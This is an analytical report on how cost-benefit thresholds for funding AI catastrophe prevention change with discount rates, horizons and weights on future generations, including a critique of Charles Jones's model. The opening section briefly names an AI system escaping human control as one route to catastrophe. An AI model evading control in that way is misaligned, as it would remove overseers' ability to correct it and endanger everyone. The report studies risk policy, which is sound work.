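# Counting Future Generations in Part: How Horizons, Discount Rates and Reduced Weights Move the Break-Even Probability of AI Catastrophe

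## The break-even probability and the two extreme ways of counting

The break-even probability of AI catastrophe is the chance of disaster at which an effort to prevent it is worth what it costs. An AI catastrophe is an event, caused by advanced AI, that kills everyone or nearly everyone. It might begin when a person uses an AI system to design a lethal virus, or when an AI system escapes human control. Governments and companies could spend much more than they do on making such an event less likely, but this would leave less money for other things people want, so the spending is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is likely enough.

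The break-even probability depends heavily on whose losses are counted. Someone who counts only people alive today can use the same tools that government agencies use for road safety and air pollution, and gets a break-even probability a little under 1% in the example below. Someone who also counts, at full weight, everyone who might ever live if humanity survives gets one so low that almost any risk above zero exceeds it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) draws the same contrast between a "person-affecting" perspective, which considers the interests of existing people, and an "impersonal" one, which includes all possible future generations. Philosophers usually define the person-affecting view more generally, as the view that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. Many read this as giving no weight to people who would never exist.

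### The formula

Let p be the probability of catastrophe without the extra effort, and let f be the effort's effectiveness, the fraction of p that it removes. If p is 2% and f is 0.1, the effort lowers the probability to 1.8%, a gain of 0.2 percentage points.

Let V be the loss that a catastrophe would bring to an average person now alive, and let M, the present-generation multiplier, be everything that counts as lost in a catastrophe divided by the loss to the living. With M = 1, only the living count. With M = 2, the losses of future people add up to as much again. The expected benefit of the effort, per living person, is then p × f × V × M. If the effort costs each person C, it breaks even when the two are equal, and solving for the probability gives

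p* = C / (f × V × M)

C and V have to be in the same unit, and years of an average person's consumption are convenient. M, f and V are all in the denominator, so doubling any one of them, whatever its starting value, halves p*.

The formula is crude in at least two ways. It assigns the same loss to each additional year of consumption given up, which is acceptable for small sacrifices but wrong for large ones. C also covers only the consumption people give up, so it leaves out any loss from delaying the benefits of AI.

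### What a life is worth in years of consumption

V comes from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to lower their own chance of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and one fewer of them would be expected to die. The $10 million is not the price of a particular person's life or the amount anyone would pay to escape certain death.

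In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this to AI. He takes $10 million as the value that US policymakers put on an average American life and divides it by consumption per person in 2023, about $56,000. By this measure, the rest of an average American's life is worth about 180 years of average consumption. That is more than the 40 or so years the person has left, because people value being alive well above what they spend.

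If the catastrophe comes ten years from now, less is at stake. Jones's representative American is 40 years old and has 40 years left to live. In ten years, that person will have 30 left, so the $10 million falls to $7.5 million. Jones also discounts the future by 1% a year, which reduces that amount by about a tenth. Dividing by $56,000 again gives roughly 120 years of consumption, the value of V in the running example.

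Both inputs have changed since. Consumption was $61,285 per person in 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Personal consumption expenditures per capita*. The US Department of Transportation's current value of a statistical life for the same year is $14.2 million, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). With those figures, 180 becomes about 230, and 120 becomes a little under 160. Jones's round number is therefore, if anything, low by the standards of official practice, though that practice is less settled than it was. In January 2026 the EPA stopped calculating the money value of lives saved when it sets rules on fine particles and ozone, saying its past estimates were too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026).

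These numbers are American, but a catastrophe would kill people everywhere. Measuring V in years of consumption makes the numbers easier to apply elsewhere, because poorer people have both less to spend and a lower measured value of life. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025), a discussion of Jones's paper, puts both income per person and the value of a statistical life in Europe at about half the US level, which would leave the ratio between them about the same. Remaining lifespan also carries over, since Bostrom uses 40 years as the average for the world's population. The ratio may not hold in much poorer countries, but the running example assumes that it does.

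### Counting only the living

Suppose that everyone gives up 1% of a year's consumption in each of the next ten years. The total cost is a tenth of a year's consumption, so C = 0.10. For an American in 2025 that means about $610 a year. For the United States as a whole it means a little over $210 billion a year, since FRED's *Personal Consumption Expenditures* has national consumption running at about $21.4 trillion at the end of 2025. Suppose also that the effort removes a tenth of the risk, so f = 0.1, and that V = 120. The value of f is an assumption for illustration, and no measurement lies behind it. With M = 1,

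p* = 0.10 / (0.1 × 120 × 1) ≈ 0.0083, or about 0.83%.

On these assumptions, someone who doesn't care about future generations should still support the effort if the chance of catastrophe over the decade is above about 1 in 120. For comparison, the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites were 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

The threshold changes fairly little when the value of life changes. If the catastrophe came immediately rather than in ten years, V would be 180 and p* would be about 0.56%. With the Transportation Department's figure and 2025 consumption, p* would be about 0.64%.

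A more worrying problem is that agencies designed the value of a statistical life for small changes in risk. The EPA has in mind reductions of up to 1 in 1,000 per year. Near the threshold, the running example stays within that range, because removing a tenth of a 0.83% risk lowers each person's chance of dying by about 1 in 1,200 over a decade. Jones's best-known illustration falls outside it, because a person pays to avoid a 1% risk entirely. At $10 million per statistical life, that comes to $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. People have limited money, so they would probably pay less for a large cut in risk than scaling up the small-risk figure implies. The living-only threshold is therefore more reliable than any claim about how much to spend when the risk is far above it.

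Chevalier raises a different objection: Jones has to assume that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of losing each person, but government spending suggests a much lower valuation. Her test case is asteroid defence. She estimates, generously, that the United States spent $3 billion to lower the ten-year probability of an asteroid wiping out its population by about 12 in a million. That is about 4,000 expected deaths avoided among 340 million people, at around $0.75 million each, compared with $7.5 million in Jones's calculation. Using a tenth of Jones's value in the formula lowers V to 12 and raises p* to 8.3%.

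Adopting 8.3% on this basis would be a mistake. Chevalier acknowledges that people may value survival highly but have trouble judging very small probabilities, and that a country which deflects an asteroid pays for a benefit that others enjoy free. In a survey she cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should do no work on asteroid defence. Low spending under those conditions is better evidence about budgets than about what people would lose. Her point about adding up lives still holds, but the formula can include it. V covers what each living person loses, and anyone who thinks extinction destroys something more can add it to M.

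### Counting an astronomical future

The other extreme goes back to a 2003 argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, often called the astronomical waste argument. If an advanced civilization could settle the stars and support enormous numbers of worthwhile lives, each year of delay loses many of those lives. But never getting there would lose far more, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the good future would last a billion years, raising the probability of reaching it by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or 10 million years. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

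The argument works only if future lives are good on the whole, their value adds up across people without diminishing returns, and a life does not count for much less because it comes later. It must also be a loss if people who could have existed never do, which the usual person-affecting view denies.

Space settlement is not essential. In a passage from 2013 that Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes in order to dispute it, Bostrom sets aside both space colonization and minds running as software and still puts the expected loss above the value of 10^16 human lives. About 8 billion people are alive now. If each future life counts the same as a present one, 10^16 lives make M about 1.25 million, and the running example gives

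p* = 0.0083 / 1,250,000 ≈ 0.0000000067,

or about 1 in 150 million. David Thorstad's series of posts is about ways in which such estimates come out too high, and they may well be inflated. It would take a very large correction to matter here, though. Cut the number of future lives by a factor of a thousand and the threshold is still only about 1 in 150,000.

A threshold this low is awkward even for people who want more spending on AI risk. If a catastrophe has a probability of one in a million, f stays at 0.1, V stays at 120 and M is 1.25 million, the expected benefit of the effort is worth 15 years of consumption for every living person. Everyone could give up half of their consumption for almost thirty years and the effort would still pass the test. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, call this overshooting. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among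 the most important considerations in present choices. They argue that one of the main arguments for it implies that humanity should reduce the risk of extinction even if the present generation has to make extreme sacrifices. They think a democratic government cannot use such an argument to set policy, and does not need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments do. The 0.83% threshold is consistent with the claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports more spending, provided the risk is above the threshold and the effort works.

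### The views in between, and how well the effort works

Several positions avoid both extremes.

- A finite horizon, H, counts everyone who lives within a set number of years at full weight and nobody after that.
- A pure rate of time preference, δ, makes welfare count for a little less with each year that passes, only because it comes later.
- An official social discount rate is the yearly rate that a government tells its agencies to use in cost-benefit analysis, and it marks down future consumption partly because people are likely to be richer.
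- A fractional weight, w, gives every future person the same fixed share of full moral weight, however distant they are.

Each of them amounts to choosing an M above 1. Most of the drop in p*, in percentage points, comes from the first few increases in M. Raising M from 1 to 3 lowers the threshold in the running example from 0.83% to 0.28%. Raising it further, even to astronomical values, can lower the threshold by less than another 0.28 percentage points.

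The effectiveness of the effort matters just as much, and people argue about it less. Because f and M multiply each other, someone who overestimates f by a factor of ten makes the same error in p* as someone who sets M ten times too high. Jones's baseline settings are a useful check. They have half of the risk beyond the reach of any spending, and a full year's GDP removing half of the rest. A tenth of a year's GDP, spread over ten years, would then remove only about 3.3% of the total risk, a third of what the running example assumes. The living-only threshold rises to about 2.5%, and it would take an M of 3 to bring it back to where it was. (Jones's full spending model does not reduce to this formula, and recommends large outlays even at a 1% risk.)

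The table gives p* for the same cost, with V = 120.

| Fraction of risk removed (f) | M = 1 | M = 3 | M = 10 | M = 1.25 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.3% | 2.8% | 0.83% | 1 in 15 million |
| 0.033 | 2.5% | 0.84% | 0.25% | 1 in 50 million |
| 0.1 | 0.83% | 0.28% | 0.083% | 1 in 150 million |
| 0.3 | 0.28% | 0.093% | 0.028% | 1 in 450 million |

Nobody has good evidence on which row is right. Jones tries a wide range of values instead of defending one. Gilson (2026) reports that in about a third of Jones's simulations the best amount to spend is nothing, either because the risk is negligible or because the effort would not work. If f is below about 0.0008, p* exceeds 100% for someone who counts only the living, so the effort would not be worth its cost even if catastrophe were certain. A large enough M can make an effort with a tiny positive f worthwhile, but it doesn't help if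 f is zero, and it makes things worse if f is negative. Bostrom warns that badly executed pauses in AI development could do more harm than good, and the more weight future people get, the worse such a mistake would be.

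## How a rule for weighting future people becomes a multiplier

A rule such as "discount welfare by 1% a year" yields a value of M, the present-generation multiplier, only when it is applied to a population. The simplest population to use has a constant size and ages spread evenly from 0 to 80, with everyone living to exactly 80. The living then have 40 years left on average, which is also Bostrom's figure for the real world. Unless a source is named, the multipliers below are original calculations from this model.

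The population lives one year of life each year for every person now alive. People alive today account for all of that year at the start, half of it 40 years from now, and none of it after 80 years. Their share totals 40 years per person now alive, and people not yet born account for the rest.

### Counting up to a cut-off

Suppose that every year of life counts in full until H years from now, and nothing counts after that. The total is H years per head, of which 40 belong to the living, so

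M = H / 40.

A century gives M = 2.5 and a millennium gives M = 25. In the running example, the break-even probability falls from 0.83% to 0.33% with a horizon of a century, and to 0.033% with a millennium. (Why anyone should stop at a particular date is a separate question from the arithmetic.)

The formula works only for horizons of 80 years or more, because a shorter one would also cut off some of the years that today's children can expect to live. For a 40-year horizon it gives M = 1, which leaves out everyone not yet born. But people born during those 40 years would live a total of 10 years per member of today's population before the cut-off, so M is 1.25 if all the remaining years of the living still count.

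A horizon can also apply to births. Counting the whole life of everyone born in the next century, including the years after the century ends, gives M = 3.5 instead of 2.5. The extra 1 comes from the remaining years of the people alive at the cut-off. In a constant population they have the same ages as people today, so they also have 40 years left on average. The gap is therefore exactly 1 whatever the horizon. It matters a good deal for a century, lowering p* from 0.33% to 0.24%, but hardly at all for a millennium.

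### Discounting year by year

With a pure rate of time preference δ, a year of life lived t years from now has a weight of e^(−δt). Whether δ may be above zero is a matter of dispute, but its effect on M is easy to work out. The population lives one year per head every year without end, so the discounted total is

∫ e^(−δt) dt, from 0 to ∞, = 1/δ.

After t years, a fraction 1 − t/80 of today's people are still alive. Their part of the total is

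∫ (1 − t/80) e^(−δt) dt, from 0 to 80, = 1/δ − (1 − e^(−80δ)) / (80δ²).

Dividing the total by the living people's part gives

M = 1 / (1 − (1 − e^(−80δ)) / (80δ)).

At 1% a year, the total is 100 discounted years per head and the living account for about 31 of them, so M is about 3.2. The table covers other rates and includes the running example's threshold and 1/δ.

| Pure rate of time preference (δ) | M | p* | 1/δ, in years |
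|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25.7 | 0.032% | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 5.7 | 0.15% | 200 |
| 1% | 3.2 | 0.26% | 100 |
| 1.5% | 2.4 | 0.35% | 67 |
| 2% | 2.0 | 0.42% | 50 |
| 3% | 1.6 | 0.52% | 33 |
| 7% | 1.2 | 0.69% | 14 |

V stays at 120 years of consumption in every row, because what people pay to lower their own risk of death already reflects how much they discount their own later years.

In the rows for 3% and 7%, the figures are pure rates of time preference, and very few people would defend pure rates that high. Discount rates of that size usually come from cost-benefit analysis and partly reflect rising incomes, which may have no place in a calculation about lost lives.

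Discounting at δ gives the same total, 1/δ years per head, as counting everyone in full for 1/δ years and then stopping. The multipliers differ slightly because discounting also shrinks the living people's part. For rates up to about 2%, M is close to 1/(40δ) + 2/3. A horizon of 1/δ years gives 1/(40δ) if it cuts lives off at that point and 1/(40δ) + 1 if it counts them whole, so discounting falls between the two, somewhat nearer the latter. Someone who discounts at 1% would therefore spend about the same amount on preventing a catastrophe as someone who cares only about the next hundred years.

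Discounting at 1% a year puts about 37% of the total weight after the first century and 14% after the second, while a hundred-year cutoff puts none there. The two rules are therefore equivalent only if the population in each future year is about the same as today's. A population boom in 150 years would raise M under the discount rate but not under the cutoff.

One variant discounts only people who are not yet born. The living then keep all 40 of their remaining years, so M at 1% is about 2.7 instead of 3.2, and the threshold is 0.31%. Under this variant, a year of life 34 years from now would count in full for someone alive today but for about 0.71 for someone born next spring. Weighting two people differently in the same year is closer to favouring existing people than to discounting time, so the version in the table better represents a pure rate of time preference.

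Some rules reduce the weight by generation instead of by year. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers a "selfish gene" perspective, in which a child counts for slightly less than half as much as a parent because it carries half of the parent's genes. If a generation takes 30 years, halving the weight each generation is the same as discounting at about 2.3% a year, and M is about 1.8.

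### Later extinction risk has the same effect as a discount rate

Preventing an AI catastrophe in the next ten years does not guarantee a long future, because something else might kill everyone later. A constant yearly chance of extinction enters the formula in the same place as δ. Growiec and Prettner derive this for a family line that cares equally about all its descendants. Individual deaths drop out when births replace them, leaving a discount rate equal to the yearly extinction risk minus the rate of population growth.

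*High risk, low reward* makes the same point with a model that Thorstad credits to the philosopher Toby Ord, in which each century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20% a century, the expected future is worth only four times as much as one century; if it is 0.1%, the future is worth nearly a thousand centuries. In the terms used here, 20% a century is about 0.22% a year, which gives an M of about 12 even with no pure time preference.

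Both papers reach the perverse-sounding conclusion that a greater danger can weaken the case for preventing extinction, or at least fail to strengthen it. Suppose the risk is 2% in every decade forever. The expected future is then about 500 years, and removing one decade's risk saves 2% of that, or 10 years. If the risk is instead 20% in every decade, the expected future is about 45 years, and removing one decade's risk saves 20% of that, or 9 years, so the benefit is roughly the same even though the risk is ten times as high.

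This depends on the danger continuing at the same level whatever happens in the first decade. If the risk occurs only once, as Jones models AI, a higher p raises the benefit in proportion and M stays the same. Many people who worry about AI expect something in between, with a dangerous period followed by a much safer one. Thorstad thinks the evidence for that hope is weak. Anyone who shares his doubts should add the expected later risk to δ before using the table. Adding a later risk of 0.1% a year to a δ of 0.1% lowers M from 25.7 to about 13, but adding it to a δ of 2% makes almost no difference.

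### Giving everyone later a fixed fraction

A fractional weight, w, doesn't shrink with time. Let F be the number of life-years in the future divided by the number the living have left. Then

M = 1 + wF.

Adding one generation the size of the present population gives F = 2, because a newborn has 80 years to live and the average living person has 40. At full weight, M is 3. Jones also gets an M of 3 in a variant of his model that adds a generation of this size and values each newborn's life at twice that of a 40-year-old. He considers this conservative because future people may be richer and live longer. Optimal spending in his model rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. It less than doubles, although the stakes triple, because each extra dollar removes less risk than the last. The share of his simulations in which it is best to spend nothing falls from 33% to 15%.

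This rule is difficult to apply because estimates of F vary so widely. The Cold Takes blog post *debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented* gives several estimates of the number of lives at stake: 80 billion over the next ten generations, 625 quadrillion who could ever be born, or well over 10^46 if digital people count. If 8 billion people are alive now and lives last 80 years, 80 billion future lives make F equal to 20, and a weight of 10% gives M = 3. With 625 quadrillion lives, F is about 156 million, and the same weight gives an M of about 16 million. Bringing M back to 3 would require a weight of about 1.3 in 100 million.

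Measuring F in life-years also doubles an earlier figure. Bostrom's 10^16 lives gave M = 1.25 million when each future life counted the same as the loss of a present one. In life-years, M is 2.5 million, because people now alive have already lived half their lives on average. The threshold drops from 1 in 150 million to 1 in 300 million, a change that could hardly affect anyone's decision.

### Real ages and real projections

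The world's population is younger than the model's, which is spread evenly from age 0 to 80. Pew Research Center's *5 facts about how the world's population is expected to change* puts the median age at 31, compared with 40 in the model. About 40% of people are under 25, compared with 31% in the model, and 10% are 65 or older, compared with 19%. Pew projects a median age of 42 by 2100, with 28% of people under 25 and 24% aged 65 or older, so the model fits the end of this century better than the present.

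A younger living population has more years to lose, which makes M smaller. If the living had 45 years left on average instead of 40, a horizon of a century would give M = 2.2 instead of 2.5. For anyone who counts whole lives, current births make M larger. The model assumes about 100 million births a year for a population of today's size, but the real number is around 135 million and should stay there for two decades before declining slowly in the second half of the century, according to *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023). If births averaged 125 million a year over the next century and each person lived 80 years, M would be about 3.7 to 4.0, depending on whether the living have 45 or 40 years left. The model gives 3.5, which is close enough for a number that depends on so many other guesses.

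Population size is harder to estimate. In the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the main projection rises from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. It passes 10 billion in 2061, according to Buchholz's *Global population growth is slowing* (2026). That edition is still the latest the UN Population Division lists, but its revisions have trended downward. The 2019 edition projected 10.9 billion people in 2100 and continuing growth, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), while the 2022 edition projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086.

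Some demographic forecasts are much lower. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that the population will peak at only 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They think global fertility may fall below the replacement level for the first time in 2026. By contrast, Population Connection's *UN population scenarios* describes a high-fertility path that reaches 10.4 billion in 2050 and 14.4 billion in 2100. Population Connection considers a global rise in fertility unlikely, so this path is more useful as an upper limit than as a forecast.

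Evidence about population after 2100 is sparser. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes projections to 2300 by Samir KC, a demographer at the institute. In his central scenario, the population falls by 58% between 2100 and 2300, to about 4.2 billion, an average decline of about 0.43% a year. His other scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion people in 2300.

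The next table shows how these paths affect the results for a 100-year horizon, starting from 8.3 billion people in 2026, each with 40 years left to live. The results are rough because they rely on straight lines drawn between the published figures.

| Population path | M for a century | p* |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.5 | 0.33% |
| Main projection of the UN Population Division to 2100, then a decline of 0.43% a year | 2.9 | 0.29% |
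| High fertility to 2100, then constant | 3.7 | 0.23% |
| Peak of 9 billion in 2056, then a decline of 1% a year | 2.1 | 0.39% |

Even this wide range of demographic futures moves the threshold by less than a factor of two. At a pure rate of 1%, the range matters even less. If population follows the UN path and then KC's central decline, growth over the next 60 years and decline afterwards nearly cancel out, so M stays close to 3.2.

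When the discount rate is very low, M depends heavily on future population. At a discount rate of 0.1%, a constant population gives M = 25.7. If population instead follows the UN path and then KC's central scenario, M is about 16 if the population settles at its 2300 level, and under 8 if it keeps shrinking at the same pace. M is also sensitive to population when the horizon is long. In a millennium starting now, the years after 2300 would add about 2 to M if 1 billion people were alive throughout, and about 33 if there were 15 billion. The figure of 25 for a millennium therefore depends largely on a guess about how many children people will have several centuries from now.

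Some people would reject the premise that a larger population makes a future year count for more. Growiec and Prettner include a parameter for this, which runs from 0, where only average welfare in each period matters, to 1, where total welfare does. At 0, population size has no effect, so the constant-population figures are roughly right however the population changes.

### When the catastrophe comes later

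The formula for M assumes that the catastrophe happens immediately. If it happens later, some of today's people will have died of other causes, and the rest will have fewer years to lose. Ten years from now, 87.5% of the model's present population will still be alive, with an average of 35 years left, which is 30.6 years per person alive today. Thirty years from now, 62.5% will still be alive, with an average of 25 years left, or 15.6 years per person alive today. Future people's losses don't shrink in the same way, so M rises. At a pure rate of 1%, M is 3.2 for an immediate catastrophe, 4.1 if it happens ten years from now, and 7.5 if it happens thirty years from now.

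The running example puts the catastrophe ten years away, which is why V fell from 180 to 120. For this example, the multipliers in the table of discount rates should therefore be 18% to 30% larger, depending on the rate, which lowers the thresholds. At a 1% rate, p* is 0.20% instead of 0.26%. The simpler figures in the table are good enough for most purposes, because the error is small compared with the uncertainty about how well the effort works.

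The date of the catastrophe matters far more to someone who counts only the living. In the table below, V for a catastrophe in thirty years is about 52 years of consumption, after allowing for both the lost years and Jones's discount of 1% a year.

| Catastrophe comes | p*, counting only the living | p*, also counting future people at δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.56% | 0.17% |
| In 10 years | 0.83% | 0.20% |
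| In 30 years | 1.9% | 0.26% |

A thirty-year delay more than triples the living-only threshold and raises the other by about half. The living-only threshold rises partly because counting only people alive today would leave out every victim under 30 if everyone died in thirty years. Few people who doubt that never being born is a loss would want to ignore the killing of a 20-year-old. Counting everyone alive on the day of the catastrophe, but nobody who would have been born later, gives M = 1.3 for a catastrophe in ten years and M = 2.6 for one in thirty, before any discounting.

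## Counting the next few generations and stopping there

Anyone who counts a child born next year is already counting more than the people alive now, but some will not want to count people born much later. Many people care a great deal about their children and grandchildren, and a little about the people those grandchildren will know, but feel almost nothing for people living in the year 5000. A horizon between one generation and a few centuries fits that pattern better than counting only the living or counting all future generations. With a horizon of one century, the break-even probability in the running example is 0.33%, compared with 0.83% when only people alive now are counted.

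Few writers have defended a hard cut-off as a matter of principle. It appears mostly as a cautious assumption that economists add to show how much difference a little concern for the future would make. Jones calls his version "modest altruism". Beckstead, Singer and Wage describe, but do not hold, a related view that extinction is bad only for the living and for others who will be born anyway, some of whom may hope for children or grandchildren. On that view, the missing grandchildren are a loss to the people who hoped to have them. The value of a statistical life probably leaves out most of this loss, because someone who pays to lower their own risk of dying usually expects their family to survive them. Including it would put M somewhat above 1 without counting anyone unborn for their own sake.

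The best argument for stopping early is that we know more about the near future. Over a century, a very wide range of population forecasts gives an M between about 2 and 4, whereas over a millennium M depends on guesses about family size in the 2500s. It is also easier to judge whether lives will be worth living in 2080 than in 12,080. Stopping early also requires no beliefs about settling other planets or running minds on computers. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, discusses the view that very small probabilities should be ignored in practical decisions. She doubts that space settlement and digital minds are improbable enough to ignore, but someone who disagreed with her could leave both out and still count the next few centuries.

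It is also easier politically to ask voters to pay for their grandchildren's safety than for the safety of 10^16 strangers, because most voters already care about their grandchildren. This is much of the reason Shulman and Thornley want to keep longtermism out of catastrophe policy.

### Earlier valuations of extinction

Economists and lawyers were putting a price on human extinction well before anyone applied the method to AI. The best-known attempt is by Richard Posner, an American federal judge, in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, explains that Posner argued a simple cost-benefit framework could usefully assess four dangers: asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. The worry about the accelerator was that a collision might create an object that destroyed the Earth. According to Slate's *Risky Business*, Posner put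 the cost of extinction at $600 trillion and the yearly probability at 1 in 10 million, and admitted that the figures were arbitrary. Multiplying them gives an expected loss of $60 million a year.

About 6.4 billion people were alive in 2004, so Posner's $600 trillion figure for extinction comes to roughly $94,000 each, even if future people count for nothing. He used a much higher value elsewhere. In a talk that Reason reported, he priced a bioterrorist attack killing 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, based on $7 million per life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. These figures put a higher cost on the deaths of 100 million Americans than on human extinction. At $7 million per life, the deaths of 6.4 billion people would cost about $45 quadrillion, 75 times his figure for extinction. The value he put on each life therefore mattered far more than whether he counted only the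 living or also a century of their descendants. Mises Daily treated the $600 trillion as a reason to reject this kind of calculation. A more modest conclusion is that an estimate with a short horizon can still be wrong by a factor of 75.

Jones cites both Posner and Jason Matheny as using the value of life to argue for spending more on extinction risks. Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) counts all future human lives, not just the next few generations, when valuing the prevention of extinction, and estimates the cost-effectiveness of asteroid defence as an example. Jones's own paper is a better test of how counting one extra generation changes the result.

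### Jones's model

In Jones's model, a representative person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. Spending more on reducing the risk leaves less to consume over the next ten years but improves the chance of being alive afterwards. Spending is optimal when the last dollar of consumption given up is worth as much as the extra chance of survival it buys.

Let s be the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk in each of the ten years, and let p₀ be the risk if nobody spends anything. (Jones writes the risk as δ, which here means only pure time preference.) With his baseline settings, the risk that remains is

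p(s) = p₀ × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^(10s)).

The first 0.5 is the half of the risk that no spending can remove, and the other half is halved again by each 10% of GDP spent every year for ten years. Jones sets p₀ at 1%. The stake is the value of the life the person would lose, about 122 years of consumption after the ten-year wait and 1% annual discounting. He also assumes that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, so the loss in welfare grows faster than the amount given up.

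The optimum in this baseline is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. That removes two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves 0.67%.

Adding one future population, which Jones treats as tripling the stake, raises the optimum to 29.5% of GDP. But that figure corresponds to a stake about 3.7 times as large, because he reduces the living person's remaining years to account for the ten-year wait and does not reduce the future population's lives in the same way. With an exact tripling, the optimum would be about 27.4%.

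Either way, spending less than doubles. Each 10% of GDP halves what is left of the removable risk, so tripling the stake adds about one and a half halvings to the optimum, regardless of previous spending. Giving up consumption also hurts more as spending rises. Another dollar of sacrifice hurts about 1.4 times as much as the first at 15.8% of GDP, and about twice as much at 29.5%. Almost doubling spending lowers the remaining risk only from 0.67% to 0.56%.

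To allow for uncertainty, Jones also ran 10 million simulations. He drew the risk from between 0% and 2%, the removable share from between 0% and 100%, the value of life from between $5 million and $15 million, and the time until the catastrophe from between 5 and 20 years. He varied the effectiveness of spending almost as widely.

| Simulations | Mean optimal spending, share of GDP | Runs where the optimum is zero | Runs where it is at least 1% of GDP |
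|---|---|---|---|
| Living people only | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| One future population added | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Living people only, risk drawn from 0% to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

Here the mean more than doubles, partly because a larger stake turns many of the zeros into positive amounts. Counting one more population has nearly the same effect as raising the average risk fivefold. Jones gave the same results in slides from August 2025. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios.

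### The first dollar, and a problem with the units

Jones's equations also give a break-even probability, the risk above which it is worth spending anything at all. With the baseline settings, the first dollar pays if

3.47 × p₀ × 122 > 1,

which means a risk above about 0.24%. The 3.47 measures how fast the risk falls when spending starts. Tripling the stake lowers the threshold to about 0.08%, and the slightly larger increase behind the 29.5% lowers it to 0.064%.

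These thresholds differ by a factor of ten from the result of the simple formula p* = C / (f × V × M), which gave about 2.5% when it used Jones's assumptions about effectiveness and counted only the living. The difference seems to come from a mistake about units in Jones's model. When he sets the effectiveness of spending, one unit of income is everything people earn in the ten-year period, so a year's GDP is a tenth of a unit. When he sets the value of life, one unit is a single year's consumption. The calculation of the optimum therefore measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts only one year of a sacrifice that people make for ten years.

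According to his slides, spending a full year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. For a living person with 122 years of consumption at stake, that reduction is worth about 0.31 years of consumption, less than a third of what it costs. Spending the recommended 15.8% for ten years would cost 1.58 years of consumption, for a reduction in risk worth about 0.41 years.

The next table repeats Jones's calculation but counts the sacrifice in every year of the period. All his other assumptions are unchanged. The last column is this report's own calculation.

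| Setting | Jones's optimum | Optimum with every year charged |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 2% instead of 1% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 80% of the risk removable instead of 50% | 20.8% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 12.5% | 0 |
| Value of life of $15 million instead of $10 million | 20.2% | 0 |
| Catastrophe in 5 years instead of 10 | 16.9% | 0 |
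| One future population added | 29.5% | 4.9% |

With this correction, counting one future population as well as the living matters more than Jones's results suggest. It is the only one of his eleven departures from the baseline that makes any spending worthwhile. The risk above which the first dollar is worth spending is 2.4% when only the living count and between 0.6% and 0.8% when the future population counts too, so a 1% risk justifies spending only in the second case. In the simulations, a rough recalculation gives zero spending in about 85% of runs when only the living count and about 55% when the future population is included.

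Jones's broader point still holds if the risk is higher than his baseline. At 5%, one of the median survey answers he cites, the corrected optimum is about 8% of GDP even for someone who cares only about the living. But Gilson quotes Jones as saying that people should be willing to take economically large actions "even if the probability is 1%". Under Jones's baseline assumptions about effectiveness, that claim is true only for someone who also counts at least part of a future generation.

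The correction does not change the effect of M. Tripling the stake divides the threshold by three in both versions, from 0.24% to 0.08% in one and from 2.4% to 0.8% in the other.

### How few centuries a donor needs

Kosonen considers a private donor with $10,000. She asks how long humanity would have to last for a gift to AI safety to do more good than one to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets and would save about 2.5 lives with the money. Her answer is an expected lifespan of 265 years, which people sometimes round to 250.

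Kosonen puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years at 0.1%, which she considers very conservative, and supposes that spending $1 billion on AI safety would remove 1% of that risk. The donor's $10,000 then lowers the probability by 1 in 10 billion. For that reduction to save 2.5 lives in expectation, a catastrophe would have to mean the loss of 25 billion lives. With a constant population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years, 25 billion people would live over about 182 years. Kosonen is testing longtermism, so she counts only lives after the first century. If the yearly chance of extinction is constant, humanity can expect at least 182 years after that century only if the chance is no more than about 0.38%, which implies an expected 265 years or more in all. For comparison, Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the next century is equivalent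 to 0.18% a year.

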